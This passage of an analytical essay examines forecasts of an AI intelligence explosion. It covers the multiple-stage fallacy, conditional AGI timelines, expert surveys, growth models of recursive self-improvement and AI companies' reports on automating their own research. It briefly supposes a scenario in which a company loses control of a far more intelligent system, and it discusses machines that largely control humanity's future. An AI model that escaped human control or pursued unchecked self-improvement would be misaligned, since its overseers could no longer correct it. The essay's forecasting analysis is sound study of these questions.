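| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

In conversation, people might call both 0.6 and 0.8 "probably", but over five steps, 0.6 per step gives an overall probability of 8% and 0.8 gives 33%. Someone who divides the path into ten steps and refuses on principle to assign any of them more than 0.9 cannot get an overall probability above 35%, whatever the evidence. Reaching 50% in ten steps requires an average of about 0.93 per step.

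### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one, or about 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four. By Silver's figures, he had at most a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but betting markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

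Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to explain an error Yudkowsky described. The error is to list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them, which produces a small number that reflects the method more than the outcome's likelihood. A low estimate in August may still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was to think that a candidate who had already won four stages would have only an even chance in each of the next two.

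That mistake is easy to make because each factor has to be conditional on all the earlier steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is easy for machines, in which case each of five steps has a probability of 0.95, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a probability of 0.25. Taken alone, every step has a probability of 0.6, and five such factors give 0.08. The correct figure is

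0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ = 0.39

If the first four steps have happened, research is almost certainly easy, so the fifth has a probability of 0.95 rather than 0.6. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on the earlier steps tend to adjust too little. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes our opinion of him less than watching him win them.

People also tend to choose middling probabilities, and a warning against overconfidence can make this worse. As Arbital points out, the market's 75% corresponds to something like an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. The 90% might have looked overconfident without a market price to support it. Nielsen's upper limits carry the same risk, although the effect is small with only three steps.

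A third problem is that the outcome may be reachable by other routes. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that all of them happen, which is too low if the outcome can happen without some of them. One of Nielsen's readers noted that people could copy human-level software without educating each copy, and could run it faster than a brain. This might transform the world even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a person, so C might not need B. An explosion might also begin with machines that are excellent at AI research but poor at many other things, which would not count as A. If a five-step story has a probability of 0.33, and there is a 20% chance of an explosion by some other route when the story fails, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.46.

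Supporters can make the opposite mistake by listing routes instead of steps. Five independent routes with a probability of 0.2 each give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8⁵). If each probability is really 0.05, that chance falls to 23%. If all five routes depend on the same unsolved problem, they are not independent, and the calculation overstates the chance that at least one succeeds, even when each probability is right.

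### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not use this style of reasoning at all. One of his examples was the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), jefftk replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no alternative route worth counting. For example, he had not worried much about the cost of running a simulated brain, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap computers. He was also not looking for reasons to say no, since he wanted cryonics to work and, before doing the calculation, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

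He admitted that people find it hard to imagine several surprising events and adjust fully to them, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he thought going through the steps was still better than guessing a single number for something large and uncertain. Businesses do this when they estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and he reported that they do much better with separate figures for each stage. Those businesses have records of earlier visitors, while nobody has comparable records for intelligence explosions. He also noted that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of failure, one of them the disputed cryonics estimate, which is too few to show that the method usually does harm.

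A more general reason to keep the method is that a long story is less probable than it feels, as experiments on the conjunction rule suggest. Suppose a writer describes how a company automates its programming, then its research, then gains a large lead, then trains a far more intelligent system, and finally loses control of it. A reader who finds each event 80% likely after the previous one may feel that the whole story will probably come true, but its probability is 33%. jefftk makes the related point that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take or how much it will cost.

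Multiplying the probabilities of the steps correctly gives the probability that they all happen, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The dispute is over which error people are more likely to make. People who judge a whole story by how convincing it sounds tend to overestimate its probability, while people who estimate many steps separately may underestimate it. We can check for underestimation by merging and splitting steps. If we give a step a probability of 0.6 and then split it in two, the new probabilities have to multiply to 0.6, as 0.75 and 0.8 do. If we are inclined to give each part 0.6, the product is 0.36, so at least one of our three estimates is wrong. The first version of the cryonics estimate failed a test of this kind because its many categories of "other" problems together gave a 75% chance of failure.

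### Dates with a condition attached

Even a careful conditional forecast can mislead readers who forget the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

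The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute left out this condition in one of its headings, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but stated it in the text below.

To remove the condition, we multiply by 0.8, which lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to 40%. The chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is also about 40%. All these dates are for AGI, and an intelligence explosion would still have to follow.

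The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called AI 2027, uses a different condition. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and do not allow for governments or companies deciding to slow down. Like Chalmers's conclusion with its clause "absent defeaters", the forecasts leave out some of the things that could delay the outcome.

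In November the group moved its dates earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition, so Nordmann's complaint about conditionals that lose their "if" applies to it, though not to the text.

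The missing condition could change the forecast a lot. Suppose someone gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The overall probability is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40

so an event that is likely on the condition is unlikely without it. A slowdown was a live possibility at the time. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for a voluntary global one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump did not. Lifland and colleagues themselves urge companies to pause. If companies take that advice, 2027 could pass without a superhuman researcher and the forecast would still not have failed.

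The new dates also depend on the evidence behind them, which comes mainly from an investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Under even the most aggressive version of their earlier model, such a large effect by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. When they keep only the runs of the model that match the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. When they also require the effect to have been only 1.2 times in May, the date moves later.

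These dates assume that the estimate is right, but METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. A forecaster who wants an unconditional date has to average over that range and over the possibility that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues partly do this by comparing several methods, which give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028.

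The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that the evidence points to earlier dates but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with Lifland and colleagues, but he does not attach their condition to his figure, so part of the difference may come from the chance of a slowdown.

### Different events under one name

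Mowshowitz also warns that people who discuss AI "timelines" often mean different things. They may mean the time until some capability exists, until it affects the physical world, until AI does AI research without people, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. Each can have its own date, even for someone who expects them to follow one another quickly.

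In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published probabilities that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement. These are easy to misread as probabilities of superintelligence. The successor might be only slightly better, and the next one might improve by less. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of such a successor by a certain year, and that superintelligence would follow by the same year in half of those cases, their probability of superintelligence by that route is 25%.

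It is easy to mistake another quantity for a probability, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in an earlier report. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the question had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", over "moderate" and "slow", in 2030. The blogger titotal explained the difference, and the institute corrected the wording.

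The share of the panel that an expert predicts will choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely should then predict a share of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicts a share of 23% must think rapid progress only about 4% likely. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others may have too, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

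The institute defended its question by saying that researchers can check in 2030 what the panel says, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. It also said the mistake did not affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking experts directly how likely they think rapid progress is.

### What surveys ask about an explosion

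Thorstad writes that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis, and he cites five surveys. The figures he gives from the two 2016 surveys are for human-level AI. In one of these, by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2050 and 90% by 2070. In Nielsen's terms, such answers help estimate P(A) but not P(B | A), and Thorstad is prepared to grant the first while rejecting the second.

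The other 2016 survey began a series by the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. In each round, researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the fourth round.

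When respondents in the latest round were asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. It is hard to see why some occupations would still need people 56 years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply. The researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the dates differ so much, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap. A forecaster who wants P(A) for the year 2060 would get a figure above one half from the question about tasks and below one half from the question about occupations, so the choice of wording alone could change the final product considerably.

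The sample also has limits. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to the second factor in November and December 2025. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of questions about how AI that improves AI might cause an explosion of capabilities. The published highlights cover possible signs of such a process, such as scores on hard programming problems, hiring of junior staff, company valuations and the size of data centres. They do not include a probability for the explosion itself.

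The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was a large error, and the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. But the set contained only 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of them, so GPT-5.2's five added just two to the total. Experts who are too cautious about test scores may also be too cautious about an intelligence explosion, but they could still be right that better programming will not lead to one.

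METR (2025) had tried a more direct approach with the same institute, a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and with what effects on society, conditional on several hypothetical results. This design makes the condition explicit and lets forecasters say in advance how a result would change their minds. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but their answers can show which results forecasters disagree about.

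In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about systems that help create a better version of themselves, which can then continue the process with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought such systems already existed, 21.4% expected them within two years, 35% expected them in three to 25 years, and 2.9% thought they would never exist. These are shares of respondents, so the first figure does not mean there is a 26.2% chance that such systems exist.

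Only 5.9% of the same researchers thought that superintelligence already existed, so at least a fifth of the sample must believe that machines can already improve themselves in this way but are not yet superintelligent. These researchers may expect superintelligence to follow soon, or think that each improvement will bring a smaller gain than the last.

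## When self-improvement speeds up: growth models and the evidence for them

Even if machines already improve themselves, an explosion will follow only if large gains keep coming quickly through many generations. Philosophers have debated this mainly through Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Economists use growth models and have begun to estimate the quantities in them from data.

### The proportionality thesis

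In his 2012 reply, Chalmers states the thesis that a gain in a designer's intelligence brings an equal gain in the intelligence of the systems it can design, but only for systems of a certain class. The thesis might therefore stop holding above some level of intelligence.

McDermott pointed out that an endless series of improvements can add up to a finite amount. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... gets ever closer to 1 but never passes it. Every machine in a sequence could therefore design a better one without any of them exceeding a fixed level.

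Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. A machine counts as the next in the sequence only if it exceeds the one before by at least a fixed amount, δ, so an infinite sequence would pass every limit. This answers the formal point but leaves open whether the sequence will continue. Suppose that successive machines gain 10 points, 5 points, 2.5 points and so on, and that δ is 3 points. By Chalmers's definition, the sequence ends after two gains, at 15 points. Without the minimum gain, it would continue for ever and approach 20 points, but there is no explosion in either case. Chalmers accepts that a critic can still ask whether each machine will produce a successor that meets the definition. He argues that it will, but his argument depends on the proportionality thesis.

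But a limit need not be low. Suppose the first machine improves on its designer by 10%, and each later percentage gain is a fixed fraction of the one before.

| Each gain as a share of the last | Where intelligence levels off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times the starting level |
| 95% | 7 times |
| 98% | about 130 times |

The proportionality thesis is false in all three cases. Yet in the last one, intelligence passes a hundred times the starting level after 144 generations, compared with 49 if the gains did not shrink. An explosion can therefore happen even if the thesis is false, as long as the gains shrink slowly enough and the generations are short.

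The superteacher parody is a useful test of the thesis because Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching. Machine design differs because a company can copy a better program onto all its computers at once, whereas every pupil has to start from the beginning. Copying increases the number of researchers rather than their intelligence, and the economists' models begin with this effect.

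### A simple growth model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. If S is the quality of AI software and E is research effort, then

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × E^λ

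Here λ determines how much more research effort speeds up progress, and β determines how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. With constant effort, the software improves by the same percentage every year if β is 0. If β is 1, it improves by the same absolute amount every year, so percentage growth falls.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so E = kS for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

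dS/dt = c × S^(1 + λ − β), where c = k^λ

Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, c × S^(λ − β). This rate rises with S if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use that figure for how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of AI training.

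| λ | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | Takes 13% less time | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Takes the same time | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Takes 15% more time | 91 months |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times form a converging series like McDermott's. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 35 months, which is physically impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1. Chan and colleagues accept this but do not know how much progress is possible before that happens. When r is 0.8, progress slows from the start, yet software still becomes a thousand times better in under eight years. If that were enough for AI++, Chalmers's prediction that AI++ will follow within decades could come true without any acceleration.

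The assumption that E = kS is easiest to defend when better software means software that needs less computation to run. If the software becomes more capable instead, a company gets better researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that the two are interchangeable. They call this assumption potentially questionable, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, greater efficiency produces more research labour from the same computers, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share does not shrink, extra copies of the AI help less and less, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

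### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad focuses his criticism on the growth that is supposed to follow human-level AI. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and largely control our future.

Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad stresses that the growth also has to last. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. Population grew very fast for part of the twentieth century, but forecasters now expect it to level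 off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He writes that it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that our evidence does not rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

Another reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept Moore's Law going only by increasing its research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks replacing people with machines would not solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

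These figures show that β is above 0, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Moore's Law is an encouraging example for believers in an explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. Part of the extra effort was spending on equipment, which would not increase in a software-only explosion, so r for researchers alone would be lower. Even so, research can become much harder while r stays above 1.

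Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Possible bottlenecks include search algorithms, which may already be close to the best possible, and mines and factories, which take time to build. He also expects physical constraints to slow growth. Chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These constraints apply mainly to hardware, so they are weaker objections to an explosion in software running on existing computers.

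His remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

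This evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by about ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale measures how much better a machine has become at designing machines. Thorstad can fairly ask supporters to name a scale on which intelligence has grown exponentially and to show that design ability grows as fast.

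Thorstad thinks Chalmers has not adequately supported the proportionality thesis. Part of Chalmers's support is the observation that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers. If we compare only design ability, it is not obvious that Turing's machines had any, or that his own was only slightly above average.

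Thorstad is slightly unfair to present the Turing passage as Chalmers's whole case against diminishing returns. Chalmers also argued that a more intelligent designer might leap to a distant, much better kind of design and so get further than someone who improves an existing design step by step. But Chalmers offered no measurements of how often such leaps succeed or how far they go, so Thorstad's demand for evidence still applies.

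Thorstad argues against Bostrom in more detail. Bostrom calculates how fast intelligence grows by dividing skilled design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort required for one more unit of intelligence. If a machine's design effort is proportional to its intelligence I and recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = kI, which is exponential growth. Bostrom goes further and assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. This gives dI/dt = kI², and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. This assumption is equivalent to setting β = 0 in the simple growth model with λ = 1.

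Bostrom bases this on the supposition that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he says roughly matches Moore's Law and software advances. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's Law was not constant and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. Both points are correct, but his figures do not support his further conclusion that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit. Effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but the last of the 21 doublings added about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first, so the effort per extra transistor fell enormously. To reach his conclusion, Thorstad needs his other point, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

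Thorstad finds most of Bostrom's other scenarios plausible but too modest to give us reason to expect rapid growth through several orders of magnitude. In these scenarios, engineers simplify a brain emulation, train an AI on the whole Library of Congress or buy faster hardware. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but finds no evidence that it is likely, and asks Bostrom for the evidence that would take the claim from "bare possibility to scientific plausibility".

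### Estimates of r for AI research

Thorstad's examples of diminishing returns come from drugs, farming and chips, while Eth and Davidson (2025) look at AI research itself in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI systems able to automate AI research could start a runaway feedback loop even without more computer chips. Their evidence is how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms, which suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models how much progress would speed up at first and how far software is from its limits. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so they are not independent evidence that r is high.

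Chan and colleagues use estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that slows down.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Reaching that point takes about a year and a half if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

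The third doubling in this calculation takes 2.6 months, but training a leading model can take three months or more. The calculation therefore holds only if companies find a way around long training runs almost immediately. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or training more efficiently, but they do not know how far either method can go.

The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates, so the value of λ matters less than whether r is really above 1.

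The estimates may be too high. They come from years in which computing power was also growing fast, as it would not be in a software-only explosion, and some software improvements are useful only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when there is little. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who published papers in a field, which could bias the result either way. Chan and colleagues describe all these problems and still conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. Their evidence makes that conclusion more plausible than Thorstad allows, but the intervals are too wide to justify much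 confidence in it.

### Whether computing power would be a bottleneck

If AI systems reached expert level and cost no more to run than today's, they would vastly outnumber human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) per day, and that a day of research work takes an AI about 500,000 tokens. Their estimate is therefore 20 million AI researchers, with a reasonable range of 2 million to 200 million. But the computing power for experiments would not have grown, so most of these AI researchers might be unable to test their ideas.

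Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this would stop an explosion. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. Their conditions are given below in the notation of the simple growth model, with γ as the weight of computing power in research.

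| Researchers and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Replace each other easily (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Replace each other to some extent (σ = 1) | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Are both indispensable (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

The top row is the condition that r exceeds 1. In the middle row, an r above 1 may not be enough for an explosion. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the weight of computing power would also have to be below about 28%. In the bottom row, research would have to become easier as software improves. If that were true, even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

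To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies buy much more computing per researcher when it gets cheaper, computing and researchers are good substitutes. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58.

But researchers may need experiments almost as large as the leading models, and those models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because computing power became much cheaper while each near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

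The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training. Their estimates would be the same with any other fixed ratio, but would change if the ratio varied over time. Another estimate is that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year, although it may define the two categories differently.

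Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both the large amount of compute that experiments need and the time that training takes. One is that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. This does not help in the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model, because the same algorithms make the leading models effectively larger, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A better solution would be for AI to learn more from small experiments. If results from experiments at a thousandth of the full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many. But a single improvement of this kind does not change the condition for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

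### Whether the threshold has been reached

The estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already contributes enough to research to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They also object to Good's "unquestionably", because even a machine that designs better machines may face diminishing returns or a bottleneck.

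They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many tests. Their condition has three factors, and the product has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point) × (extra points from better algorithms)

They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. The last factor is 6.5, based on the finding that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The product exceeds 1, meaning that each point leads to more than one new point, if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%. A 15% rise in effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds about one point.

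Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a point contributes now by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would require about a ninefold gain.

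The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are also only one input to research, so making them four times as productive does not quadruple research effort. This suggests that the true contribution per point is below 9%.

But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If all of the gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the contribution is probably increasing.

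The threshold is uncertain too. They mention another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the condition would already hold at 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that runs coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster and progress is the same, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

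Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the contribution without surveys. Older research implies that a one-point gain in capability is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. For the effect to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half. The companies do not publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

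Cunningham and colleagues' best guess that AI has not reached the threshold is therefore reasonable, but a different choice among published figures can reverse it. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also write that AI has not yet reached the threshold and is probably approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not a separate measurement.

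Even if AI passes the threshold, the acceleration may be brief. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that part can make the whole more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples, and cite several observers who think AI is still finding only the easiest improvements.

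The acceleration may also be narrow. AI might become much better at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers quickly, but not at work that depends on judgement or slow experiments. This is the correlation obstacle that Chalmers described. On the other hand, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this feedback loop out of their calculation because it is slower, but it could keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone would not.

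### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff used to copy short pieces of code from chatbots into their own files, before coding agents began writing whole files. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also says that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Outsiders have not confirmed either figure.

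AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people divided the remaining 74% among themselves, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if AI mostly does work that nobody would otherwise have done. The share of code AI writes has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but an engineer can add more lines without making the next model better.

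A chart from an OpenAI report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, shows the daily cost of coding agents for the company's median researcher. The cost rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, with a steep climb from late July. Willison guesses that the climb began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that OpenAI expects the agents to be worth the money, but not how much faster its research has become.

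Evidence about the quality of the work is mixed. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step in a research project than human researchers did 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Like a human researcher, an AI that is good at most research tasks but regularly gets stuck on a few may still hold up a whole project.

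METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is stronger evidence of feedback than any share of code written by AI, because it concerns the pace of progress itself, which is closer to what the growth models describe. But a single doubling of the pace could also happen below the threshold, for instance if AI took over the easy half of the research and then got no better at the rest. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if the pace kept rising even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips.

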